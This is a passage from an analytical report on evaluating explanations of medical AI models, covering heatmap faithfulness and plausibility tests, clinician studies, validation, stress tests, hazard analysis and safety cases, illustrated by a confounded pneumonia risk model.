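A heatmap is dangerous when it marks the lungs but the model uses the tag. A radiologist who sees it has no reason to object, and may trust the model more than if she had seen no heatmap. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that an explanation like this can deceive its user. A heatmap that marks the tag gives her a reason to reject the model, even though it looks much worse.

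Suppose a developer tries ten heatmap methods on the faulty model and keeps the one that radiologists find most reasonable. She will discard every method that marks the tag. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, warn against choosing a method by plausibility alone for this reason. They also warn that an unfaithful explanation may lead a doctor to reject good advice.

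A faithful explanation isn't always enough either. The heatmap may correctly show that the model uses the lungs but not that it is responding to a chest drain there. Or the radiologist may see that the heatmap marks the tag and still follow the model's advice, much as clinicians did in the Michigan trial.

### Deleting what the heatmap marks

The usual test of faithfulness is a deletion test. Researchers hide the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, rerun the model, hide more, and plot how its performance falls. If the model relies on the highest-ranked pixels, performance drops early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a faithful heatmap gives a large area.

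Jin and colleagues compare each heatmap with a version of itself in which the values are in random order:

$$\Delta\text{AUPC} = \text{AUPC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AUPC}_{\text{heatmap}}$$

where AUPC is the area under the deletion curve, between 0 and 1. They tested 16 common methods on models that grade brain tumours and find torn cartilage in the knee, both from MRI scans. For one of the tumour models, the best method had an area of 0.18 against 0.87 for random deletion, a difference of 0.68 after rounding. The worst method scored −0.02, slightly worse than chance. For one of the knee models, even the best method scored only 0.05.

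Hiding pixels in a deletion test can produce an image unlike anything the model saw in training, a well-known weakness that *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists among the problems with measures of faithfulness. The model may then fail because the image is strange and not because it has lost its evidence. Jin and colleagues, for example, replaced the hidden pixels in brain scans with zeros, which left black holes in the scans. The random comparison corrects for this only partly, since scattered black dots are strange in a different way from one large black patch. Deletion tests can also miss evidence that appears more than once. If an X-ray has a tag in two corners and the model needs only one, hiding either tag does not change the prediction.

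For hidden risks, a worse problem is that the deletion score is an average over images, so the test can miss the same rare cases as the AUC. If a model uses a tag in 1% of images and the lungs in the rest, an explanation method that always marks the lungs will be right 99% of the time and score very well.

Jin and colleagues also ran a test on artificial brain scans. The tumour's shape always matched its grade on one type of MRI scan, but only 70% of the time on another. When the two types disagreed, the model's answer followed the first at least 99% of the time, so a faithful heatmap had to mark the tumour only on the first. This test avoids the black holes, but a method may do better or worse on a hospital's own model than on this artificial problem.

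Researchers don't agree on what counts as a faithful result. In *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) removed the region of a mammogram that the heatmap marked most strongly. The model's prediction stayed the same but the heatmap changed a lot, which they took as a sign of higher faithfulness. In a deletion test, an unchanged prediction would count against the heatmap.

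Lago and colleagues would first test whether an explanation is consistent, meaning it stays similar when the image changes slightly. On artificial mammograms, heatmaps shifted noticeably when the researchers lowered the radiation dose or rotated the image, although the model's accuracy remained stable. An erratic heatmap is hard to rely on, but consistency alone is not enough, because a filter that only traces the outline of the breast could be very consistent without depending on the model at all.

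### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists

Researchers can measure a heatmap's plausibility by comparing it with a region that an expert has drawn, without asking for anyone's opinion of the heatmap. One measure is intersection over union, the area shared by the highlighted and expert-drawn regions divided by the total area they cover. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. A simpler measure, the hit rate, is the proportion of heatmaps whose hottest point falls inside the expert's region.

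In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with human experts for ten conditions on chest X-rays. All seven did worse than the experts, according to The Decoder's *Clinical AI widespread method performs poorly in benchmark*. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used 520 findings from this benchmark to test Grad-CAM on two newer models. The hit rate was 57.5% for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who marked the most representative point.

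The results varied greatly by condition. The hit rate was 96.4% for enlarged hearts on images from the hospital where the convolutional network was trained, and 5.3% for thickening of the membrane around the lungs on images from Vietnam. A heart is large and always in about the same place, so a heatmap can hit it without being very precise.

A low score is hard to interpret because the heatmap may misrepresent what the model used, correctly show that the model used the wrong part of the image, or be too coarse. Jin and colleagues therefore say that an expert's drawing shouldn't be treated as the correct explanation. A record of where experts look shouldn't be either. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of five radiologists in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*. On one measure, Grad-CAM heatmaps matched the radiologists'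 gaze about as well as their gaze matched one another's. That makes the heatmaps plausible, but the model may still have used something the radiologists ignored.

### Do wrong predictions have odd heatmaps?

Plausibility would still be useful if correct predictions usually had plausible explanations and wrong ones didn't. Jin and colleagues call this informative plausibility. Chapagai and colleagues tested for it in 25,554 X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, Stanford, and two hospitals in Hanoi.

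They scored each heatmap by how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heatmap's total inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

If 80% of the heat falls in a region that covers half of the image, $E$ is 1.6. The researchers then calculated how often a correct positive finding had a higher score than a wrong one. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance. They did the same for the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the threshold for reporting a disease. These are the results for the convolutional network.

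| Images from | Heatmap's concentration on the chest | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The heatmaps gave useful information only in Hanoi, and even there less than the model's confidence did. Much of their usefulness there probably came from a different mix of diseases, since within a single disease they were close to useless. Chapagai and colleagues also built an error detector from two measures of confidence, fitted it at the training hospital and added the heatmap score. Adding the score could not have improved detection by more than 0.011 in any setting. In Hanoi it made detection worse for the convolutional network, because the detector had learned to treat a concentrated heatmap as a slight sign of error, when in Hanoi it was a sign of a correct prediction.

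The design of the network helps to explain why the heatmaps added so little. The convolutional network averages a grid of local evidence to get its score for a disease. If $M(u,v)$ is the evidence at each of $N$ grid squares, $z$ the score and $b$ a constant, then

$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = N(z - b)$$

and Grad-CAM displays the positive part of $M$. The heatmap shows where the evidence lies, but it isn't a second opinion. A confident false positive also comes from strong evidence, which usually lies in the chest as well.

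This is good evidence against using such heatmaps to catch individual errors, but $E$ is a crude measure. A heatmap that marks the wrong lung scores as well as one that marks the right lung. A radiologist would notice the difference, but the study had no human readers.

Comparing the plausibility of explanations with the correctness of predictions also fails when treatment confounds the outcome. If a pneumonia model rates an asthmatic patient as low-risk and she survives after intensive care, the prediction appears correct, so a plausible explanation counts as a success. To test whether explanations reveal this kind of fault, researchers need models that other evidence has already shown to be faulty.

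### Ratings and decisions

Many studies simply ask people what they think of an explanation. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects questionnaire items used to measure understanding, many of which ask participants whether they understood without testing whether they did. Opinions can still indicate how convenient an explanation is. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), participants rated heatmaps 2.73 for understandability, compared with 3.67 for boxes drawn around the suspicious area and 3.24 for no explanation.

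Including decoys makes ratings of explanations more trustworthy. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), three radiologists rated 160 heatmaps: 140 from two real methods, 10 ideal maps based on expert drawings, and 10 random maps. If a radiologist rates the random maps about as highly as the real ones, her ratings are weak evidence about the methods. The ideal maps set a standard only for plausibility, because the experts made their drawings without reference to the model.

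Clinicians may also not be looking for hidden faults. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), an earlier paper by Jin's group, 83% of participants said they would check a heatmap to verify the AI's decision, and none chose checking for bias. The percentages suggest only six people took part. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues showed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses conflicting explanations of the same alert, produced by two methods. The conflict didn't worry them much as long as the alert was accurate. All the alerts in the study were accurate, but if a model were faulty, such a conflict might be the only clue to the fault.

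Judging explanations by user satisfaction can favour the wrong one. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021), 80 students played patients consulting a simulated AI that diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome and corrected this to coeliac disease weeks later. Some students saw a chart of the likely diseases each week, with reasons. Others received only an introduction that explained how the system worked and warned that its first diagnosis could be wrong. The weekly reasons raised satisfaction around the time of the correction. The introduction did not, although students who received it understood better than the control group why the diagnosis had changed. A developer who chose explanations by satisfaction would therefore drop the only one that disclosed the risk in advance.

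To measure an explanation's effect on decisions, researchers have to record how often clinicians follow right and wrong advice with and without it. Suppose a model is wrong about 100 of every 1,000 patients, and an explanation reduces how often clinicians follow wrong advice from 40% to 30% and right advice from 90% to 85%. Clinicians then follow wrong advice for 10 fewer patients and right advice for 45 fewer. The explanation is worth having only if following wrong advice does more than 4.5 times as much harm, on average, as ignoring right advice.

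A single accuracy figure hides this trade-off. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar et al., 2025) describes how an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator examined a pilot study. In the study, explanations of individual predictions raised clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy overall, but the group was still concerned about over-reliance on the AI's suggestions.

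### How close a test comes to real use

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sort evaluations into three levels by how closely they resemble real use. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal stand-in for quality, such as a deletion score. In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives an example in which doctors make diagnoses with the system's help and researchers compare their performance with a reasonable baseline.

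*Explain To Decide* (2023) lists some of the simplified tasks. In forward simulation, a person sees the input and the explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, she predicts how the output would change if the input changed. Counterfactual simulation would suit hidden risks well. One could show a doctor the explanation of a pneumonia model and ask how the predicted risk would change if the patient also had asthma. If she answers that it would rise, she hasn't understood the model, however clear she finds the explanation. Even if she answers correctly, she might not see that the pattern is dangerous, so a full test would also have to ask whether it is.

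*Explaining Explanations* (2018) notes that researchers may use simplified tasks when they can't fully test the real goal, such as finding errors in safety-critical tasks. Finding errors is the use of explanations that matters most for this report, and it is hard to test directly.

### Guidelines for clinical explanations

Jin and colleagues turned these ideas into five requirements, drawing on interviews and questionnaires with 30 neurosurgeons. An explanation should be understandable without technical knowledge, relevant to how doctors reason, truthful about the model, and quick enough to compute. Its plausibility should also help doctors judge the model's prediction. Truthfulness comes before plausibility, because a doctor who judges an explanation assumes that it describes the model.

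None of the 16 heatmap methods met the requirements for truthfulness or informative plausibility, so Jin and colleagues don't recommend any of them for clinical use. The heatmaps were understandable, but only partly relevant to the doctors' reasoning. A hospital that tested only whether its staff understood the heatmaps would have approved them. The tests covered two tasks, both on MRI, so some of these methods may do better on other tasks.

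Lago and colleagues use a different order, testing consistency first, then plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness. They sensibly want to avoid wasting doctors' time on poor explanations, but a method that fails on plausibility may never be tested for faithfulness. Their order could eliminate an explanation they describe themselves, which marks patient information in the background of an image and correctly describes a flawed classifier. Plausibility is a safer filter when researchers apply it to a model they know is sound, because a faithful explanation of such a model should look reasonable. *Closing the trust gap in medical imaging AI* reports that a newer framework in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* also begins with technical robustness.

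### Reviews of the evidence

Systematic reviews suggest that few studies come close to testing whether explanations expose faults. Ud Din and colleagues included 51 papers in their review and rejected 90 because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. They searched for terms related to physicians and surveys, so the proportion of papers without such an evaluation is probably higher in the field as a whole.

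The 51 studies had a median of 10 clinicians. The reviewers rated eight studies at low risk of bias and 31 at high risk, partly because they automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. Thirty-three studies explicitly measured whether clinicians understood the explanations, and six tested safety.

Only the breast cancer study, in which more explanation made diagnoses less accurate, was both among those six and among the eight with a low risk of bias. The other seven studies with a low risk of bias include a survey that did not test diagnosis and an experiment whose 118 participants were not experts. A low risk of bias means that a study answered its own question fairly well, but that question may not have been about safety.

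*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies of trust, none with a low risk of bias. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no clear effect in three, and had mixed effects in two. In one of the studies with mixed effects, 41 doctors and pharmacists used an AI tool for chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations. Measuring only trust could therefore make such explanations look successful.

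### An explanation as a screening test

When the aim is to find hidden risks, it makes sense to evaluate explanations as doctors evaluate a screening test. Here, a tester screens models for faults by flagging each model whose explanation looks wrong to her. Suppose that 20 of 100 models are faulty, and that she flags 60% of the faulty models and 40% of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
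|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 48 | 56 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Only 12 of the 44 flagged models are faulty, or 27%. Of the 56 that she passes, 8 are faulty, or 14%, compared with 20% before the test. If $p$ is the proportion of faulty models, $s$ the sensitivity (the share of faulty models flagged) and $f$ the false-alarm rate (the share of sound models flagged), then

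$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} \approx 0.27$$

The tester caught 12 of the 20 faults by flagging 44 models, but flagging 44 at random would catch about nine. The share of flagged models that are faulty also depends on how common faults are. If only 5 of the 100 models were faulty and the tester's error rates stayed the same, the tester would flag 3 of them along with 38 sound ones, so just 7% of the flagged models would be faulty.

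Whether such a test is worth using depends on how the hospital acts on the result. If it rejects every flagged model, it loses 32 sound ones. If it instead runs a slow but decisive check on only the flagged models, it avoids 56 checks but misses 8 faulty models. If the decisive check is quick, such as adding a tag to some X-rays and rerunning the model, the hospital should check all 100 models and skip the explanations. The worst use would be to treat a reasonable-looking explanation as proof of safety, since one in seven of the models that passed is faulty.

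### What a good study would report

A study has to include sound models and report the false-alarm rate as well as sensitivity, because a tester who flagged every model would have a sensitivity of 100%. It should also give both figures for each kind of fault, because a method that finds nine out of ten hospital tags but no confounding by treatment would have a high overall sensitivity if most of the planted faults were tags.

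The testers shouldn't know which faults to look for or how many models have one. Someone who knows about a tag will look in the corner of the image, and someone who expects half the models to be faulty will flag more of them. The testers should also be clinicians, at least for faults that take medical knowledge to recognise. An engineer may notice a tag but see nothing odd in a low predicted risk for asthmatics.

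A control group should inspect the same models without explanations, using only performance figures and sample predictions. Suppose this group flags 45% of the faulty models and 25% of the sound ones. Of the 100 models above, it would flag 9 faulty and 20 sound ones, so 31% of the flagged models would be faulty, a slightly higher share than with explanations. The testers with explanations would have caught three more faults but raised 12 more false alarms, which might only mean that the explanations made them more suspicious. Without the control group, the researchers would credit the explanations with all 12 faults that these testers caught.

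The number of models matters as much as the number of testers. With 20 faulty models, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 78%. Narrowing the interval to about 10 percentage points either way takes more than 90 faulty models. Researchers would learn very little about how often explanations reveal faults by having 50 clinicians inspect the same two models, although they would learn a good deal about the clinicians.

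Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed experiment had several of these features, including testers who were given no warning and a group that saw no explanations. But the researchers asked participants whether they would recommend a model, not whether they had found a fault in it. A medical version would need clinicians as testers and at least some faults like the asthma rule.

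## Could validation and monitoring find these risks without explanations?

If clinicians could catch nearly as many faulty models without explanations as with them, a hospital might do better to spend its time on testing. Several philosophers, lawyers and doctors have argued something similar. They accept that models can contain dangerous patterns but think evidence from patients is a better safeguard than a description of the model.

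### Medicine without mechanisms

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this position reliabilism and traces it to the philosopher Alex John London, who set it out in 2019. London compares models with other medical interventions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies people's moods. Convincing explanations have also supported bad treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials disproved this theory. On this view, a hospital should test whether a model improves patients' health, preferably in a randomised trial. If it picks a less accurate model because it insists on an explanation, some patients will go undiagnosed.

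In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) criticize post-hoc explanations. An unfaithful explanation may make a doctor feel that she understands the model when she doesn't, which they call "ersatz understanding". They point out that many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe and rely on the regulator and other experts. They think doctors could trust models in the same way, and they want regulators to demand clinical trials of at least some higher-risk devices.

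They make an exception for models that ration scarce treatments such as dialysis. For these, they would accept a less accurate model if it is interpretable, because people should be able to see how it decides who gets treated. A pneumonia model that decides who gets a hospital bed seems fairly close to these cases.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) wrote of the "false hope" of current explanation methods. They think explanations can be useful for studying a model in general but not for judging one prediction, according to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025). A doctor often can't tell whether the explanation for a particular patient makes sense, so she falls back on intuition.

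### Trust, oversight and fault-finding

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) take the opposite view in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. They consider good performance sufficient only where no explanation is possible. They give several reasons, which need different evidence.

Amann and colleagues expect explanations to build trust, making doctors more willing to use a model if they can see what it considered. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 71% of intensive-care staff doubted that AI could be used reliably in their decisions, or were unsure. But trust only benefits patients if the model is reliable, and a convincing explanation would make the faulty pneumonia model more dangerous. Abgrall and colleagues also cite a study in which members of the public cared more about accuracy than explanations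 in medical cases such as stroke diagnosis. A trial showing that a model is accurate might therefore win people's trust without any explanation.

Amann and colleagues also argue that doctors need explanations to oversee a model. Even a well-validated model will be wrong about some patients, and a doctor who disagrees with it needs a way to work out who is right. They concede that explanations help mostly with systematic errors, such as those caused by unrepresentative data, and much less with random ones. Cinà and colleagues think that explanations are easier to judge for health records than for images, because an entry such as "glucose" has a clear meaning and a highlighted patch doesn't. Grote worries that without explanations doctors will have little to do except defer to the model.

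Oversight is needed, but the experiments with clinicians described earlier give little reason to think that current explanations meet that need. In the Michigan trial, for example, heatmaps undid little, if any, of the harm from biased models.

The argument about finding faults is stronger. Cinà and colleagues suggest that developers could use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before anyone pays for a trial. Abgrall and colleagues give the example of a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted deaths in intensive care from many unselected variables. A closer look revealed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. Using these visits would improve the model's results in a test on past patients, but the model would go wrong if religious visits became more or less common.

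Babic and colleagues accept that researchers may find post-hoc explanations helpful for generating hypotheses or improving a system. Ghassemi and colleagues also see a use for explanations of how a model behaves in general, so the two groups disagree less about using explanations to find faults than their papers' titles suggest. They disagree mainly about whether to require explanations and whether to show them to doctors at the bedside. Ordinary tests might still find the same faults.

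### Testing at another hospital

In a well-known 2018 example of external testing, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images, so the network could score well by recognising where an image came from. Ranking the images by source alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of about 0.86.

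Amann and colleagues use this study to argue that explanations let developers catch such faults before clinical validation, which saves time and money. Explanations might do that, but here the drop in performance at other hospitals was enough to show that something was wrong. Their claim that the model had learned nothing clinically relevant also seems too strong, since an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana is far better than chance.

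The study also shows that collecting data from several hospitals isn't enough. Pooling the two sources produced the highest score and made the shortcut more useful. Developers have to keep at least one hospital out of the training data.

An external test can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital, as patients' shoulder position may have in the covid-19 models. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a systematic review, says a model could remain acceptably accurate at a new site while relying on different features there. It recommends that external tests check explanations as well as predictions. Many developers don't run external tests, and *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, another review, found only a few studies that used data from other institutions.

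Grote thinks the comparison with drugs fails here. Doctors often assume that a drug's average effect in a trial will carry over to ordinary practice, provided the trial included the relevant kinds of patient. But a model can fail at another hospital in the same city because the cameras or the labels differ. Grote cites a model for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists in development but couldn't grade many of the images from a clinic in Thailand because the lighting was poor. This is a good objection to relying on a single trial but a weak argument for explanations, because the obvious remedy is to test the model at each hospital that wants to use it.

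### Testing subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the missed hip fractures with a subgroup test and the chest-drain problem by reviewing errors, without explaining either model.

Small subgroups are the main difficulty. Suppose a model detects 80% of cases in some group. To measure that figure to within 10 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, the developers need

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.1^2} \approx 62$$

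patients from the group who have the disease. If the group makes up 1% of all patients with the disease, they need about 6,200 such patients in the test set. They will also get false alarms if they test many groups. With 100 groups and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about five groups will seem to differ from the rest even if the model works equally well for all of them.

### Changing one input

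In a stress test, developers change one detail of a patient's record and run the model again. Grote describes a similar test by Tomašev and colleagues on a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They set individual variables' weights to zero to see how the predictions changed. Grote considers this a useful sanity check but not a guarantee, because the model has so many inputs and doctors don't know which of them should matter.

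For the pneumonia model, a developer could take $n$ past patients, run each record once with asthma and once without, and calculate the average difference:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x_i, \text{asthma}) - f(x_i, \text{no asthma})\bigr]$$

If asthma multiplies the predicted odds of death by 0.8, a patient's predicted risk falls from 10.9% without asthma to 8.9% with it. A doctor who sees that $\Delta$ is negative will know that something is wrong. The test measures the model directly, so it doesn't depend on a faithful explanation, and it doesn't put any patients at risk.

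The test can still miss the fault if the model gets the same information from another column. If the model has learned that people who use inhalers survive pneumonia, changing only the asthma entry may have no effect, so the developer would have to change the inhaler prescription as well. Some changes also create patient records unlike any in the training data, and the model's predictions for them may be unreliable.

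Whether this test does without explanations is debatable. If the developer repeats it for all 46 features and gives a doctor the results, the doctor has a simple global explanation of the model. LIME also works by altering inputs. The difference is mostly in whether the person checking the model already suspects a particular feature. Someone who suspects a problem with how the model treats asthma needs one number, whereas someone with no suspicions has to look through the whole list, as she would with the curves of an interpretable model.

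Babic and colleagues would let users try such changes themselves. They mention a decision aid that doctors and expectant parents use together when a baby may be born extremely early. It can show how various uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation. A doctor could use a pneumonia model in the same way, for example by removing asthma from the record and checking whether the predicted risk goes up.

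### Live patients

A hospital can run a model silently on current patients, recording what it would have advised, before staff see its predictions. This can expose problems that don't appear in a tidy research dataset. With the pneumonia model, for example, the first live patient with a normal heart rate would reveal the gap in the recorded heart rates. Silent running can also show whether predictions arrive before doctors begin treatment. But it can't show how doctors will react to the advice or what will happen to patients if doctors follow it.

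Monitoring continues after doctors start using the model. Epic's sepsis model shows what can happen when thorough testing comes late. Hundreds of US hospitals already had access to it when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published their external evaluation in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It would have raised alerts in 18% of all stays, with only about one alert in eight for a patient with sepsis.

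Researchers could see this poor performance without an explanation of the model. They could also investigate one likely cause, the model's reliance on doctors' suspicions, by leaving out later predictions, as in the analysis described in the first section. That analysis was a stress test that varied which prediction times were included instead of varying a patient's features, and someone had to suspect the problem before running it.

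### The asthma model under each test

Confounding by treatment is much harder to find through validation. In the invented hospital from earlier, every asthmatic with pneumonia gets intensive care and 6% die, while 25% would die at home. The model predicts a risk of 6%. The table shows what would happen with 100 asthmatics under different checks. It also includes a hospital that gives intensive care to half of its asthmatics and treats the rest on an ordinary ward, where 15% die.

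| Check | Deaths predicted | Deaths expected |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out patients at the same hospital | 6 | 6 |
| Another hospital that gives all asthmatics intensive care | 6 | 6 |
| Silent running at the same hospital | 6 | 6 |
| Another hospital that gives half of them intensive care | 6 | 10.5 |
| Use of the model to send asthmatics home | 6 | 25 |

The faulty model passes the first three checks, even if the developers analyse asthmatics separately. The subgroup analysis would make the model look especially good, since its prediction for asthmatics is exactly right. Testing it at more hospitals with the same policy would make everyone more confident in it.

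Testing the model at a hospital with a different policy could reveal the fault, but only if enough asthmatics go there. Among 50 asthmatics, the model would predict three deaths, while the hospital should expect about five. Even if the true risk were 6%, five or more deaths would occur 18% of the time, so most people would attribute the difference to chance. Developers who noticed it might also correctly conclude that the second hospital provides worse care, but overlook the danger of using the model to send asthmatics home.

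Defenders of validation can reasonably reply that the model is accurate about deaths under existing care, and that a hospital should use it only for the task on which it has passed a test. That rules out using it to decide who can go home, because nobody has tested it for that. This rule would prevent the harm, but a hospital that wants help with that decision would need evidence about asthmatics who don't get intensive care. If the records included treatments and some comparable asthmatics had gone without intensive care, researchers might be able to estimate their risk. Otherwise the evidence would have to come from another source, such as a trial.

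Suppose the hospital runs a trial with 2,000 patients, 10% of whom have asthma, and uses the model to triage half of the patients. Among the 100 asthmatics in each group, 25 die with the model and six without it. If the other 900 patients in each group die at a rate of 11%, the totals are 124 and 105 deaths. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time, so the trial could find no statistically significant difference despite 19 extra deaths. If the model also improved care for its other patients and reduced their death rate to 9%, the totals would be 106 and 105, which would hide the harm to asthmatics.

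An analysis of asthmatics alone would make the harm obvious, but someone would have to plan that analysis. A real trial would probably cause fewer deaths than this one, because doctors could overrule the model and a safety committee could stop the trial early. Even so, a trial can expose the fault only by letting the model's advice affect patients.

Monitoring has the same drawback, though it could work quickly. If the hospital sends home 20 asthmatics a month and tracks them separately, the model will predict about one death a month and the hospital will see about five, a difference that would be hard to dismiss as bad luck. But patients who die at home or in another hospital may not appear in the hospital's records, so the model could seem to be doing very well.

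Other faults don't show up in monitoring, because acting on the model's predictions makes them come true. In the cancer centre imagined by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the patients who lose their radiotherapy die soon, as the model predicted, so its measured accuracy stays good or even improves. A hospital that monitors only accuracy would take this as a reason to keep using the model.

### Asking clinicians what could go wrong

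Hazard analysis, which engineers have long used for aircraft and chemical plants, starts from the possible harm instead of from the model. Developers and clinicians go through each decision the model will influence and ask how its advice could be wrong, which patients would suffer, how badly, and whether anyone would notice in time. For the pneumonia model, the worst error is to send home a patient who needs intensive care. So they should ask doctors which pneumonia patients routinely get urgent treatment, because the records will make those patients look safer than they are.

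An emergency doctor could well answer "asthmatics". The developer could then run the stress test on asthma and find the fault within minutes, without an explanation and before the model affects anyone. This is probably the best argument that explanations aren't necessary for finding confounding by treatment. It works because the doctor knows something about the hospital that isn't in a table of predictions and deaths.

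The pneumonia project gives this idea some support, because its researchers reasoned the same way in the 1990s when they worried that pregnant women might also have received prompt treatment. But nobody seems to have raised chest pain or chronic lung disease until Caruana and colleagues saw them in the curves of an interpretable model two decades later. A hazard analysis might still have found them, since a systematic interview with emergency doctors might have brought up chest pain almost immediately.

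Other faults would be harder to find through an interview. Doctors know that they treat high sodium, but they might not guess that the recorded risk starts to fall at 150. Staff might mention a priest's visit if asked what they do when they expect a patient to die, but few people would think to ask. For a hidden signal in an X-ray, such as the patient's shoulder position, an interview could produce only a general warning about shortcuts. Explanations are more useful for these faults because they can suggest things to test that nobody had listed.

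Researchers could easily compare the two approaches by counting how many planted faults each of two groups of clinicians finds. Both groups would get a description of the data and the model's planned use, but only one would also get explanations of the model. Until someone does this, claims about which approach finds more faults are mostly guesswork.

### Explanations in a safety case

Yan Jia, John McDermid, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, who work on the safety of critical systems, have proposed combining these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The argument breaks that overall claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The researchers applied this approach to a model that advises when to take intensive-care patients off a ventilator, using explanations as part of the evidence. They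 concluded that explanations can be a valuable part of a safety case but aren't enough to establish safety.

A safety case for the pneumonia model might include the claim that it doesn't underestimate risk for patients who normally receive urgent care. A high AUC would not be evidence for this claim, even if it were measured across many hospitals. The developers would have to work with emergency doctors to list the groups of such patients, run a stress test for each group, and find outside evidence about how untreated patients fare. They could then inspect the model's curves or SHAP plot to look for groups the doctors had missed. If another condition appeared to lower the risk, they would add it to the list and test it too.

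In this arrangement, developers use explanations to identify possible risks, then test each one separately. A false alarm takes some of their time but doesn't lead them to reject a sound model. A reassuring explanation is only weak evidence that a model is safe. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial, similarly treats accuracy, faithful explanations, users' understanding and benefit to patients as separate properties. Evidence for one is a reason to test the others.

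How much the explanations add depends on whether they catch faults that the other methods miss. If a hazard analysis and an inspection of explanations each missed 40% of faults, and they failed independently, using both would miss 16%. Their failures probably aren't independent, because the same clinicians may do both jobs. A doctor who doesn't know that asthmatics get special treatment won't mention it in the hazard analysis interview or object to the curve in the explanation. It would make sense to have different people read the explanations, including someone from the wards that treated the patients in the data.

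## Who must foresee the risk, and what must clinicians and patients be told?

A hospital that never asks its emergency doctors which patients get urgent treatment may learn about a fault like the asthma pattern only after patients have died. Device regulators make the manufacturer mainly responsible for checking for such faults before anyone uses the product. After an injury, courts can also hold the hospital or the clinician responsible.

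### Foreseeable to a maker and to a court

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Under it, the maker documents the device's intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses that the maker did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The maker then lists the hazards of both and reduces the risks in a fixed order of preference: safer design, then protective measures, then warnings and instructions.

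Suppose a company sells the pneumonia model only for forecasting how many patients will die, which it does well. A hospital that is short of beds starts using it to decide who can go home. The company did not intend this use but should have considered it, because it is easy to predict. The company can also predict that busy doctors will accept the model's advice without checking it. If it knows about the trials in which explanations did little to prevent this, it can hardly treat an explanation as a sufficient safeguard.

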